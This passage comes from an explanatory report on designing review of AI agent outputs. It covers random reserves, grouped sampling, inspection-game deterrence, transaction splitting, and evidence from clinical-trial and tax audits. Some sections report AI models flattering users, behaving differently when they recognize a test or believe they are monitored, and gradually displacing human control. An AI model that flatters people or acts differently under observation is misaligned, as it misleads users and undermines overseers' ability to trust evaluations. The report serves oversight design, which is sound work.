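With four times as many decisions, this limit only doubles, so the limit on the average shortfall per decision halves. The mathematics doesn't cover neural networks, but a similar result seems plausible for them if retraining works about as well as it has so far.

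The delay k in correcting a fault matters as much as the stakes of each decision. In the constructed example, a fault that makes every message wrong costs about $26,000 if the team corrects it within a day, but $720,000 if the team takes four weeks. Messages worth $20 each are therefore low-stakes in this sense only if someone is watching for faults.

The argument also depends on the feedback measuring the harm. In the ChatGPT case it didn't, and more training on users' ratings could have made the flattery worse. Sharma and colleagues found a similar weakness in a model that Anthropic had trained to score replies for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It sometimes gave a higher score to the reply with more potential to undermine the user's judgment.

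Kulveit and colleagues go further and argue that AI could gradually weaken people's ability to make corrections at all. They say that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because these institutions depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labor, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. If AI replaced most of this labor, people would have less money to spend, and their strikes and protests would have less effect. Companies that kept close human oversight would also lose business to faster competitors that did not.

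This could happen even if each AI system did exactly what its owner asked. A reviewer could read every output and find no errors. Kulveit and colleagues also expect the pressures to reinforce each other, because companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence laws and public opinion.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse. In his view, people interpret new technologies and organize for or against them, so a society is unlikely to move toward disaster without serious opposition. Even the expectation of advanced AI could provoke a reaction large enough to change its course.

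This criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance and argue that it could backfire. For example, a government could tax AI profits and support people who lost their jobs. Those people would then depend on the government, which would no longer depend on their taxes. But Kulveit and colleagues don't show that such pressures would outweigh the opposition, and Jedlička's historical comparisons, which he calls mainly heuristic, don't show that the opposition would outweigh the pressures.

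The ChatGPT update supports Jedlička up to a point, since OpenAI reversed it within days. However, the change was sudden, so people could compare the new version with the one they had used the week before. If the model had become equally flattering over two years, far fewer people would have noticed. The unexplained rise in the Claude data is closer to this gradual change.

### Reviewing some items at random

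A random reserve is the part of the review budget that a team spends on items drawn at random, regardless of their risk score. In the constructed example, the team could keep reading all 100 class C changes, use 40 reviews for refunds, and draw the other 60 at random from the 9,900 messages and refunds. On average, the random draw would include about 55 messages and 5 refunds.

Moving 60 reviews from refunds to the reserve would increase expected losses by about $380 a week, a small cost if the messages may contain a fault the team can fix.

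The reserve's main limitation is that 60 reviews rarely find a rare error:

| Share of items that are wrong | Chance that 60 random reviews include one | Reviews needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 1,300 | 5% | about 3,900 |

The last row uses the Claude study's rate of conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs. A team that sampled 60 conversations a week would need about 65 weeks for a 95% chance of reading at least one of these. A fault that appears in 1% of conversations would probably turn up within five weeks.

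Random selection does not help if reviewers can't recognize the problem. To detect a shift in tone, they could compare the old and new versions' replies to the same request, without knowing which is which, and say which flatters the user more. If the versions were equally flattering, reviewers would choose the new one about half the time, and the chance of their choosing it 60 or more times in 100 would be only about 3%. If the new version was more flattering in 70% of pairs, 100 comparisons would almost certainly reveal it. OpenAI's trials with users could also include side-by-side comparisons, but they recorded which reply people preferred rather than which was more flattering.

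### Reviewing outputs in groups

If the team suspects that errors share a cause, it can group the messages by that cause and sample from every group. Suppose the week's 9,000 messages come from 30 templates, 300 from each, and one template always produces a wrong message. A random sample of 60 messages has a 13% chance of missing the faulty template. Reading one message from each template takes only 30 reviews and is certain to include the faulty one.

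The advantage is smaller when the fault appears only sometimes. If half of the faulty template's messages are wrong, two reviews per template have a 75% chance of finding the fault, compared with 64% for 60 messages drawn at random.

Grouping also protects small groups of customers. Suppose that only nine messages a week are in Portuguese and all of them are wrong, so these customers never get a correct answer. The errors cost $180, which barely affects the total, and 60 random reviews would probably miss them. Two or three reviews set aside for Portuguese messages would reveal the problem in the first week.

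To detect harm that builds up in one person, reviewers need to read several of that person's conversations together. If a customer receives 20 of the 9,000 messages, a random sample of 60 has less than a 1% chance of including two or more of them, so reviewers would almost never see a pattern. Anthropic says its safeguards work mainly on single exchanges and may miss harm that develops over time, and it suggests studying users instead. Privacy restrictions limited Sharma and colleagues to analyzing single conversations. A company would need a good reason, and probably the customer's consent, to read one customer's messages over several months.

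Grouping conversations by subject is less intrusive. In the Claude study, about 9.5% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had the potential to undermine the user's judgment, compared with almost none about software. A random sample of 30 conversations from the first group would have a 95% chance of including at least one with that potential.

Reviewers can also record a likely cause for each error and group errors by cause. Three errors from the same outdated price list will then stand out, even if they occurred in different weeks and kinds of message.

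### Adding up the losses

Auditors have to consider small errors together. The PCAOB's *AS 2810*, its standard on evaluating audit results, requires them to list the misstatements they find, except those that are "clearly trivial". An error counts as clearly trivial only if it would be inconsequential both alone and in aggregate. If 450 faulty messages a week each cause a $20 error, together they use up 45% of a tolerable loss of $20,000, so a single faulty message would not count as clearly trivial.

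At the end of an audit, the auditor must also judge whether errors the company has not corrected are material "individually or in combination" (PCAOB, *AS 2810 ARM Amendment*). Under the SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), guidance from the staff of the US securities regulator, a misstatement can be material even if it falls below a numerical threshold. An intentional misstatement may be illegal even if the amount is immaterial, according to a summary in the Journal of Accountancy (1999).

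The total has to include errors that nobody has found. Under the PCAOB's sampling standard, auditors combine the projected results of all their samples with the misstatements they found in other ways. Suppose three of the 55 messages in the random reserve are wrong, for a known loss of $60. Projected to all 9,000 messages, the loss is about $9,800. A team that counted only the losses from errors it found would report about $3,000 a year, when the true loss is $468,000.

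The loss limits for a company's separate systems also have to add up to no more than the company can tolerate. If it runs three agents like the one in the example, each has expected undetected losses of $15,400 a week, which is within a $20,000 limit, but their combined expected losses are $46,200. If the company can tolerate only $20,000 in total, each agent needs a much lower limit.

A running total can also show a gradual change sooner than separate weekly results. Suppose the error rate for messages doubles from 5% to 10%. If the team investigates at seven or more errors in a week's 55 messages, it has about a 31% chance of noticing the change in any one week. If it instead adds up four weeks and investigates at 18 or more errors, the chance is about 84%. Either rule would cause a false alarm 2% to 3% of the time if nothing had changed.

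A running total of harm based on reviews includes only what reviewers count as errors. If they approve flattering replies, the projected loss from flattery is zero, no matter how many replies they read.

### Measuring outcomes outside the queue

A company can look for harm that reviewers don't recognize by tracking how many customers later dispute a bill, close their accounts or contact it again about the same problem. These measures don't depend on anyone noticing a fault in a particular message, and they can also cover customers whose requests the agent never answered.

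Many other things also affect these outcomes, so the company needs a comparison group. Suppose it has 40,000 customers, and an update to the agent would raise the share who leave each month from 2% to 2.2%. The company gives the new version to a random half of them and keeps the old version for the rest. Detecting a difference this small with 80% probability takes about 80,000 customer-months in each group, or four months. By then, about 160 more customers will have left than if everyone had kept the old version. This is slow, but the company might never discover the effect by reading messages.

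The company also has to choose an outcome that reflects the harm. Customers who like being flattered may stay longer, so fewer could leave even as their decisions get worse. After the ChatGPT update, OpenAI said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help with advice that people come to regret, but less with the false beliefs in the Claude study. Users continued to rate those conversations well even after they appeared to have acted on the beliefs.

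Kulveit and colleagues describe a slow loss of human influence, which can usefully be measured by tracking who makes decisions. For the economy, they suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, the amount AI systems spend without supervision, and AI's share of GDP. For culture and politics, they suggest tracking the share of widely consumed content that AI creates and the complexity of new laws, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand them. They acknowledge that there is often no outside reference point for judging how well such systems serve people, and they leave open how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces them.

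A single company can apply some of these measures to itself. Each quarter, it could record the share of its refund policies, prices and hiring decisions that a person made or could have explained. If that share fell from 90% to 20% while the agent's error rate stayed the same, the company's review results would not change, and its managers would have to decide whether to accept the drop.

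## When the work adapts to the review rule

The methods so far treat errors as accidents, which happen at the same rate whatever the team reviews. That assumption fails when someone gains from a bad action and knows how the team chooses what to check. For example, an employee who configures the agent could have it pay false refunds to a friend. They would prefer a type of payment that nobody reviews.

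Game theorists have studied this problem since the 1960s as inspection games. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys uses in arms control, auditing and environmental surveillance. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) distinguishes these games from quality control, where no adversary acts strategically. Against an adversary, the main aim is to prevent violations, so a review program can succeed without finding any.

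### How much review makes a violation unprofitable

Suppose that a violation gains g if nobody reviews it, and that a review always exposes it, cancels the gain and costs the violator F. If the chance of review is p, the violator can expect (1 − p)g − pF. This is negative when:

p > g / (g + F)

von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, gives a more general formula that reduces to this one when obeying the rules is worth zero. The table applies it to the constructed example, with F at $10,000 and a gain equal to the item's stakes. The last three columns show the chance of review under three ways of using the 200 weekly reviews.

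| Class | Gain | Review rate that deters | Flat 2% | All changes and 100 refunds | In proportion to stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: routine messages | $20 | 0.2% | 2% | 0% | 0.37% |
| B: refunds | $400 | 3.8% | 2% | 11% | 7.4% |
| C: contract or payment-system changes | $14,600 | 59% | 2% | 100% | 100% |

The review rate needed to deter a violation rises with the gain from it, so deterrence is a reason for weighted review even if reviewers never catch anyone. A flat 2% is ten times the rate needed to deter violations in messages and far too low for payment changes. Stakes-proportional sampling deters violations in all three classes. Outside class C, it assigns one review per $5,400 of stakes, which is enough whenever g + F is more than $5,400.

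If F were only $2,000, the necessary rates would rise to 1%, 17% and 88%, and the same sample would no longer deter false refunds. Avenhaus and Krieger warn that people can often estimate such gains and losses only roughly, or not at all. For many of the problems they analyze, though, an inspector needs only the ratio between the two.

The result also depends on recovering the gain from a violator who is caught. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) assumes the violator keeps it, which makes the necessary rate g / F. For a $14,600 gain and a $10,000 penalty that is 146%, so reading every change would not be enough. The necessary rate also rises when reviewers miss violations, which *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) models by giving each inspection only some probability of success. If reviewers recognize 80% of the bad changes they read,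 they have to read 74% of changes instead of 59%. If they recognize half, even reading every change would not deter the violator.

Deterring violations in every class would take about 112 reviews a week: 18 of messages, 35 of refunds and 59 of changes. A team with only 40 reviews should use them all on changes. A bad change would still be worth an expected $4,760 to the violator, and reviewing refunds would not help, because a violator who can choose would pick the change anyway. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) proves a general version of this result. At the optimum, the auditor either makes a target exactly as attractive as the one the violator would choose or doesn't audit it. Using all the reviews on changes is useless for estimating total losses, because most items have no chance of being selected.

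The table assumes that the violator's gain equals the company's loss, which is roughly true of theft but not of carelessness. An employee who approves a payment change without reading it saves perhaps $10 of effort and risks $14,600 of the company's money. By the formula, a 0.1% chance of review would deter this if the review could expose the neglect and the penalty were still $10,000. The reason to read every change would then be to catch the errors.

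### Announcing the rule

It may seem safer to keep the review rates secret. The theory favors publishing them, as long as the team keeps to them.

Without a commitment, the team reviews refunds only when it expects to gain. A review costs $10 and catching a false refund saves $400, so reviewing pays only if more than 2.5% of refunds are false. Below that rate the team has a reason to stop reviewing, and if it stops, violations become profitable again. In equilibrium, 2.5% of refunds are false and the team reviews 3.8% of them. Doubling the penalty to $20,000 lowers the review rate to 2.0% but leaves the share of false refunds at 2.5%. The paradox in the 2025 paper's title is that each side's behavior depends entirely on the other side's payoffs.

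An inspector who commits to a random rule does better than one who doesn't. Von Stengel describes an inspector using a "roulette wheel" to decide whether to inspect, with probabilities the other side can verify. The inspector inspects with the same probability as before, or a very slightly higher one, and the other side's best response is to obey. If the team in the example commits to reviewing 4% of refunds, it spends $360 a week and should find no false refunds. Without the commitment, it would face about $9,000 a week in false refunds.

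The commitment is hard to keep for that reason. After a year of clean reviews, a manager may conclude that the reviews are a waste of money. A value-of-information calculation would support this conclusion if it treated the violation rate as fixed, because the findings would never change a decision. The calculation needs to include the violations that would start if the reviews stopped.

In von Stengel's model, the inspector has a limited number of inspections and the other side can count them. If the inspector commits to the random rule, the other side obeys while any inspections remain, but can violate without risk once none are left. A team that uses up its 200 reviews by Thursday has the same problem on Friday. It can avoid this by selecting each item independently, so that the chance of reviewing the next refund doesn't depend on how many reviews it has already done. The workload outside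 class C would then vary, mostly between 80 and 120 reviews a week.

Some violations continue until somebody finds them, so the timing of inspections matters too. Avenhaus and Krieger consider an inspector who can make one surprise visit, after month one, two or three, before a full check at the end of month four. The inspector's best plan is to choose among those dates at random, with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. A violator who starts at once can expect to go undetected for about 1.8 months, and would do no better by waiting one or two months to start. The inspector can use these probabilities without knowing what the violator stands to gain or lose.

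Blocki and colleagues also assume that the people being audited know the rule, either from watching the auditor or because the auditor publishes it. Their example is a hospital that checks whether employees have looked at patients' records without a good reason. They compare a sound audit rule to a sound encryption method, which has to work even when everyone knows how it operates. Only the result of the next draw should stay unknown.

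### Splitting a large action into small ones

US banks generally have to report any cash transaction of more than $10,000. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, describes a man who saw a teller filling one out and learned from her roughly where the limit was. He then opened accounts at several banks in one county within two and a half weeks and deposited more than $540,000, in amounts between $9,000 and $9,900. A jury convicted him of nearly 60 felonies. In another FinCEN case, the owner of a limousine business handed over two stacks of $10,000, then took $100 off each when the teller began the report.

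A fixed threshold for review gives people the same reason to stay just below it as a reporting limit on deposits does. Removing $200 from a $10,100 deposit is enough to take it below the reporting limit. Under stakes-proportional sampling, where the chance of review is proportional to the amount, the same reduction would lower that chance by only about 2%.

Suppose that the team reviews every payment of $400 or more and none below. Someone who splits a $14,600 payment into 37 parts of about $395 avoids review completely. If the team instead draws payments independently at one per $5,400 of stakes, each part has a 7.3% chance of selection, and the chance of drawing at least one of the 37 is:

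1 − (1 − 0.073)³⁷ ≈ 94%

Cutting the payment into even smaller parts hardly helps the violator. The total stakes remain the same, so the chance of drawing at least one part for review stays above 93% however many parts there are.

Drawing one part for review helps only if the reviewer then looks for the others. If the reviewer treats it as a single bad payment, cancels it and imposes the $10,000 penalty, the violator keeps about $13,500 on average from the other parts. The violator expects to lose $9,400 in penalties, and so still gains about $4,100 by splitting. If the reviewer traces and recovers the whole $14,600, the violator expects a net loss of about $8,500. A reviewer who finds a bad payment should therefore check everything else that went to the same recipient.

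The team can also add up related payments before applying a threshold. Banks do this with cash. According to the law firm Klasing Associates, a bank must treat several transactions as one if it knows they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in one business day. Under a similar rule, the 37 payments would count as one $14,600 item and go into the certainty tier. A daily total would miss payments spread over several weeks, so the team should also keep a monthly total.

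A cluster of amounts just under a limit is itself a warning sign. In the limousine case, all but two of about 15 deposits were between $9,000 and $9,900. In the $540,000 case, banks reported the same pattern, which started the investigation. But a cluster may have an innocent cause, such as a popular product that sells for $399. Even deliberate splitting doesn't prove that anything else is wrong. FinCEN's *Jury Convicts Defendant of Structuring, No Illicit Origin of Funds Alleged* describes a man convicted for the splitting alone. Prosecutors did not claim that his money came from crime.

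### Calling the work low-stakes

More commonly, ordinary employees have reason to avoid review because it delays their work. If they choose the label that determines whether an item is reviewed, they can avoid the delay by calling the item routine. Many will do this when they are unsure how to label an item, without feeling that they are cheating.

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) analyzes a related problem in which people report a category that determines what they receive. One example is a US benefit for people with less than $2,000 in countable assets, where the agency can check only some of the claims. In the model, a false report leaves people worse off on average when the chance of an audit exceeds the extra benefit divided by the penalty. The audit rate therefore depends on the category people claim.

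Suppose engineers label 900 changes a week as routine and 100 as sensitive. Review delays a sensitive change by a day, which costs its team $300. A team caught using a false label must send all its changes to review for a while, at a cost of $2,000. To remove the incentive to mislabel, someone has to check 15% of the changes labeled routine, or 135 a week. That would use most of a budget of 200 reviews, although checking a label should take less time than a full review.

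Faster review is probably a better remedy. If a reviewer responded within an hour, the delay would cost the team about $12.50, and six checks a week would be enough.

A higher penalty would also reduce the number of checks. In the model by Das and colleagues, raising penalties never makes the auditor worse off. Blocki and colleagues disagree, because harsh punishment can create a fearful workplace and lower productivity. In this example, frightened engineers could protect themselves by labeling every change sensitive. If they relabeled only 100 of the 900 routine changes, the sensitive ones would take up all 200 reviews. Punishing an honest misjudgment like a false refund would therefore be a mistake.

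Both papers prove results about models and do not measure how often employees mislabel their work. A company can look for signs of mislabeling in its own records. If the number of changes labeled sensitive falls from 100 a week to 60 while engineers do as much work on the payment system as before, someone should read a sample of the changes now labeled routine. Software can also assign the label from facts such as which files changed, as long as the teams waiting for review can't edit the rules.

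### Whether penalties can deter an AI system

Some AI models behave differently when they recognize a test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six OpenAI models in a safety test and in similar situations from real use. The test measured whether an agent respected warnings it came across during a task. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), in 57% to 84% of test cases the models mentioned in their reasoning that they were being tested, compared with 5% to 24% of cases from real use.

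Surprisingly, all six models did worse in the test than in real cases, by 10 to 37 percentage points. What a model thought the test was about seems to matter more than whether it recognized that it was being tested. Models succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. In a separate experiment, telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose did. The test cases only roughly matched the real ones, and six models from one company are a small sample.

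Other experiments show the opposite pattern. Fadelli, in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, describes a study that gave ten models everyday dilemmas and a rule to follow. The models followed the rule more often when told that someone might monitor their answers, by about 5 to 50 percentage points depending on the model. According to Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic also acknowledges in its 2026 risk report that models may understand their oversight better than researchers believe.

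To decide how much real work to review, a team should estimate the error rate from real outputs rather than from a test. It should randomly select the outputs to review after the agent has finished, so that nothing about the task depends on whether a reviewer will read the output.

The experiment with ten models does not settle whether deterrence works on AI systems too. Models with large gaps often gave the prospect of retraining as their reason for following the rule, which sounds like a response to a penalty, but a model's written explanation may not be the real cause of its choice. The researchers also worded the rules differently for each value they tested, so they could not fully separate the effect of the value from that of the wording.

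The formula g / (g + F) also needs values that nobody knows for an AI model. A model has no salary to lose, and it is unclear what, if anything, it gains from a bad action or how much the prospect of retraining affects its choices. Publishing a review rate may not influence the model either, since it may never see the rate or may not respond as a person would. The threat of more review also can't deter the many errors that have no motive, such as those that occur when an outdated template makes 5% of messages wrong.

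It is safer to control the agent with measures that work whatever its motives, such as payment limits and review before a change takes effect. The deterrence rates still apply to the people who configure the agent, label its work and approve its payments, because they can profit from a false refund and can lose their jobs over it.

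## Testing whether the risk scores find the errors

A team that reviews only items with high risk scores will find errors only in those items, even if the scores are useless. To test the scores, the team also has to review some items at random over the same period and compare the two sets of findings.

### Running both kinds of review at once

Suppose a language model scores the 9,000 weekly messages in the constructed example, and the team wants to know whether the highest-scored tenth contains more errors than a random tenth would. For four weeks, the team uses half of the 100 weekly reviews left over after class C on random messages from the top-scored tenth and half on random messages from the whole class. Reviewers use the same checklist for both groups and don't know which group a message came from, because they might look harder at a message they expected to be wrong.

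| | Top-scored tenth | All messages |
|---|---|---|
| Messages read | 200 | 200 |
| Wrong | 30 | 10 |
| Error rate (95% confidence interval) | 15% (11% to 21%) | 5% (3% to 9%) |
| Loss found per review | $3 | $1 |

The difference is 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 16. The score clearly does better than chance, but it is uncertain from this sample by how much. The top tenth could have anywhere from 1.5 to 6 times the overall error rate.

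At these rates, the top tenth holds 135 of the week's 450 faulty messages, or 30%. Reviewers who followed the score would not see the other 70%. Their time would also be better spent on refunds, where each review averts $8 of expected loss. A score can therefore pass this test without changing where the reviews should go.

The team should compare the loss found per review as well as the error rate, because the two can give very different results when stakes vary. In the constructed example, a score that flagged every faulty message and nothing else would find 96% of all errors but only 38% of the expected loss.

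### Checking the score band by band

A score is calibrated if its predictions match what reviewers find. Of the messages it rates as 10% likely to be wrong, about 10% should be wrong. To check this, the team draws a random sample from each band of scores. Suppose it reads 100 messages from each of three bands:

| Band | Messages a week | Predicted error rate | Errors in 100 reviews | 95% confidence interval |
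|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 900 | 30% | 15 | 9% to 23% |
| Middle | 3,100 | 6% | 6 | 3% to 12% |
| Low | 5,000 | 0.5% | 3 | 1% to 8% |

The score predicts twice as many errors as the reviews project in the high band and far too few in the low band. These differences nearly cancel, so the predicted total of 481 errors a week is close to the 471 projected from the reviews. If the low band's true error rate were 0.5%, a sample of 100 would contain three or more errors only about 1.4% of the time. The reviews suggest that this band holds about a third of all errors, while the score predicts 5%.

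The bands are still in the right order, which is enough to rank messages with equal stakes, but not enough once the team multiplies the score by the stakes. Suppose the scores for refunds are distorted in the same way. A refund in the low band appears to have an expected loss of $2 (0.5% of $400), so it ranks behind a message in the high band at $6 (30% of $20). At the observed error rates, the refund's expected loss is $12 and the message's is $3.

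### Serious errors with low scores

Two hundred random reviews are enough to compare common errors, but they contain almost no information about rare ones. Suppose one message a week is a disguised payment change like the one in the earlier example, with a loss of $14,600. The 200 reviews have about a 2% chance of including it. If they include no such errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is 1.5%, or 135 a week.

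Testing whether the score finds rare errors is just as hard. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 15% and 5%, the team needs about 140 reviews in each group. If serious errors occur in 0.3% of top-scored messages and 0.1% of all messages, it needs about 7,800 in each group, although the score is equally good in both cases, since one rate is three times the other.

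The team can learn more by looking up the original scores of serious errors that came to light through complaints or outages. If 14 of 20 past incidents were in the top-scored tenth, that tenth would probably contain between 48% and 85% of similar incidents. Incidents that nobody has noticed may have lower scores, so this range could be too high. The team can also plant faulty items and see how high they rank, although invented errors may be easier to detect than real ones.

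### Clinical trials

Companies and universities that run clinical trials have replaced much of their full checking with targeted checking, and researchers have tested this change more carefully than similar changes in most other fields. A large trial recruits patients at many hospitals, called sites. Monitors traditionally visited every site and compared each patient's reported data with the medical record.

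Regulators first advised a risk-based approach several years before the main experiments reported their results. US and European regulators encouraged it in 2013, according to *Monitoring in practice*, a survey of academic trials in the UK. A 2016 international guideline told sponsors to develop a "systematic, prioritized, risk-based approach". Its successor, E6(R3), took effect in the European Union in July 2025, according to ACRP's *FDA Publishes ICH E6(R3)* (2025). The current European text is the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026). The US Food and Drug Administration's version, which is not legally binding, emphasizes proportionality and risk-based approaches, according to its Federal Register notice (2025).

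The largest of these experiments, ADAMON, supports doing less checking. Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring*, randomly assigned 213 sites in 11 trials to extensive or risk-adapted monitoring. At the extensively monitored sites, monitors verified all the data for every patient. At the others, they checked every consent form but verified other key data for as few as 20% of patients, or 50% at sites with noticeable problems in trials of intermediate risk. Independent auditors who didn't know how a site had been monitored then examined the files of 1,618 patients.

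The auditors found at least one major problem for 59% of patients under risk-adapted monitoring and 64% under extensive monitoring (Klatte, 2022, *Development and assessment of evidence-based strategies towards increased feasibility and transparency*). Extensive monitoring took 2.7 times as long on site. Allowing for chance, Brosteanu and colleagues estimate that it could reduce the frequency of major findings by at most 8.2%.

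This result does not prove that the risk assessment sent monitors to the right places, because the experiment had no third group with equally few checks assigned at random. Most patients had an uncorrected major problem even where monitors had verified everything, so cutting the visits may have done little harm only because they weren't very effective. Brosteanu and colleagues blame part of the problem on complicated or poorly justified trial rules, which no monitoring strategy would fix. They also left out high-risk trials, where the two regimes would have been nearly the same.

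A smaller experiment, OPTIMON, had less favorable results. Klatte reports that 40% of patients under risk-based monitoring had a major problem, compared with 34% under full monitoring. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept a difference of up to 11%, but they could not rule out one as large as 22%. The main difference was in the share of patients who didn't meet the trial's entry criteria (12% compared with 6%). Problems with consent were less common under risk-based monitoring (7% compared with 10%), perhaps because it included a remote check of consent signatures.

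Cochrane's *New monitoring strategies for clinical trials* combines the two experiments and finds almost no difference, with a risk ratio of 1.03. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.81 to 1.33, so risk-based monitoring could leave anywhere from a fifth fewer to a third more patients with major problems.

### Comparing flagged sites with unflagged ones

*Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials* (Stenning, Cragg and colleagues, 2018) reports TEMPER, a study that tested whether targeting picks out the sites with problems. In three large cancer trials, staff chose sites to visit using warning signs such as missing forms, slow answers to queries and departures from the trial's rules. The researchers matched each of 42 flagged sites with an unflagged one that had a similar number of patients and had been recruiting for about as long. Monitors made the same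 planned checks at both sites, usually within four weeks of each other. A committee that didn't know which sites were flagged reviewed the grading of all serious findings.

| Sites with at least one new | Flagged | Unflagged | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major or critical finding | 88% | 81% | 7 points (−8 to 23) |
| Major or critical finding, leaving out repeat consent | 86% | 60% | 26 points (8 to 44) |
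| Major or critical finding, leaving out all consent | 69% | 45% | 24 points (3 to 44) |
| Critical finding | 36% | 19% | 17 points (−2 to 35) |

The flags barely worked on the main measure. Stenning and colleagues had expected problems at about 70% of flagged sites and had planned to detect a difference of 30 percentage points. The flags look much better in the second row, which excludes failures to get a patient's renewed consent on time, often after a minor update about side effects. The committee recommended this analysis before seeing any results, so the researchers did not choose it because it looked good, but it was a secondary analysis of a small study.

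Repeat consent made up about half of all major and critical findings. Almost every site had at least one such problem, so the main measure couldn't separate the good sites from the bad ones. An AI team would have the same difficulty if it compared two groups of customer accounts by whether each account contained any faulty message. Counting losses, or counting serious errors separately, would test the score more fairly.

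Of the individual warning signs, only slow answers to queries, departures from the rules and staff's general concerns showed even a modest link with findings. Two signs in common use, high recruitment and missing forms, had no clear predictive value. Staff ratings of the sites before the visits didn't clearly predict the findings either. According to *Implementing monitoring triggers and matching of triggered and control sites*, the signs came from existing practice rather than evidence.

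A statistical score did better in a study by Knott that Klatte describes. Monitors found major or critical problems at 11 of the 12 sites that the score had flagged, but at only 2 of 9 sites with low scores. Regional staff had picked those nine as sites that might have problems, so the score apparently predicted problems better than they did. The evidence is weak because the study covered only 21 sites and has not been published in full. Cochrane combines it with the 42 matched pairs and gets a risk ratio of 1.83 in favor of targeting, but the interval runs from 0.51 to 6.55.

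Another experiment shows what a team may miss if it relies on central data and checks by the sites' own staff. Klatte reports that researchers randomly assigned the 196 sites of an HIV trial to annual visits or no visits, while both groups had the other checks. Monitoring found major problems for 6.4% of patients at visited sites and 3.8% at the others. Twelve patients at visited sites turned out not to have met the entry criteria, compared with one at the others. But the visits may not have been worth the price. They added about $2 million in costs, or nearly $40,000 for each additional patient with a finding, and revealed no fraud and no patient who had not properly consented.

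A high risk rating doesn't always mean more errors. *Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting* describes 214 monitoring visits in 43 studies at a Swiss hospital, where studies in the highest risk category tended to have fewer findings. The hospital used the ADAMON categories, which depend heavily on how dangerous the treatment is, so they measure something closer to the stakes of an error than to its likelihood. People may also take more care in dangerous studies. A team that tested such a rating only by counting errors would wrongly discard it.

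### Tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service's random audits allow a cleaner comparison. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) treated the audited returns as if they were the whole population of taxpayers. For each year from 2006 to 2014, the software chose 600 of more than 10,000 returns and received the auditors' findings for them a year later. The choices for the first two years were random, to provide initial training data. The table compares four ways of choosing. Its last two columns show the average error in the estimate of underpaid tax and how much that estimate varied between repeated runs.

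| Returns chosen | Underpaid tax found | Audits finding under $200 | Average error | Typical variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | $12.7 million | 53% | 1.5% | 15% |
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 37% | 16.4% | 9% |
| Mostly highest predicted, 10% at random | $41.3 million | 38% | 6.1% | 8% |
| At random, weighted by prediction | $40.5 million | 38% | 0.6% | 25% |

Targeted audits found 3.4 times as much money as random audits, but the share that found at least $200 rose only from 47% to 63%. Most of the gain came from finding larger underpayments, so comparing error rates alone would have missed it.

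Pure targeting gave a poor estimate of the total because its predictions for the unaudited returns came from an unrepresentative sample. Choosing a tenth of the returns at random cut that error by more than half, at a cost of about 5% of the revenue. The weighted method uses known chances of selection to avoid bias, but its estimates varied much more. On these figures, the mostly targeted method would usually have come closest to the truth. Henderson and colleagues still consider it unacceptable for many public purposes, because nothing guarantees that its bias will stay small.

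They also tried prioritizing returns whose outcome the software was unsure about. This selected more high-income taxpayers without finding more money. The software's errors were larger for some kinds of return, and large underpayments may be harder to predict. Similarly, an AI team that reviews whatever its scoring model is unsure about may spend its time on items that are always unpredictable.

Because every return in the data had already been audited, Henderson and colleagues could test several methods without new audits. An AI team can do the same with randomly selected items it has already reviewed. If it keeps 1,000 of these, about 50 of them wrong, it can run any new scoring method on them and count how many of the errors fall in the highest-scoring tenth. With 50 errors, the estimated share of errors in that tenth would be accurate to within about 13 percentage points. However, the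 tax study assumes that taxpayers would not change their behavior if the selection rule changed, and auditors miss some underpayment, particularly among the rich.

### Risk rankings of AI outputs

Park and colleagues also ran their benchmark at budgets other than 144 reviews. Because half of the answers are wrong, no ranking can find more than twice as many errors as random review. Ranking by risk came close to that limit with 144 reviews, selecting about 142 wrong answers, but it did much worse at finding errors that a reviewer could repair:

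| Answers reviewed | Random choice | Ranked by risk | Ranked by review value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 (5%) | 8 | 4 | 35 |
| 72 (10%) | 16 | 14 | 62 |
| 144 (20%) | 32 | 43 | 102 |
| 288 (40%) | 64 | 107 | 160 |

With the two smallest budgets, ranking by risk found fewer repairable errors than choosing at random would have. The highest scores mostly went to wrong answers that had no simple correction. With 144 reviews, a different risk score, from a stronger checking model, selected the same share of wrong answers but nearly twice as many repairable ones (84 instead of 43).

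In this benchmark, the wrong answers that the risk ranking selected were more serious than average, with a mean severity of about 2.3 on a scale from 1 to 3, compared with 2.0 for all wrong answers. But both the errors and their severities are artificial, so the result may not carry over to real work.

Evidence from real work is encouraging but limited. Reviewers who read only the 5% of code changes that Meta's score rated riskiest would find nearly four times as many causes of severe incidents as they would in a random 5%, but they would still miss four out of five. The score also relies on a record of past incidents rather than on asking a model how confident it is.

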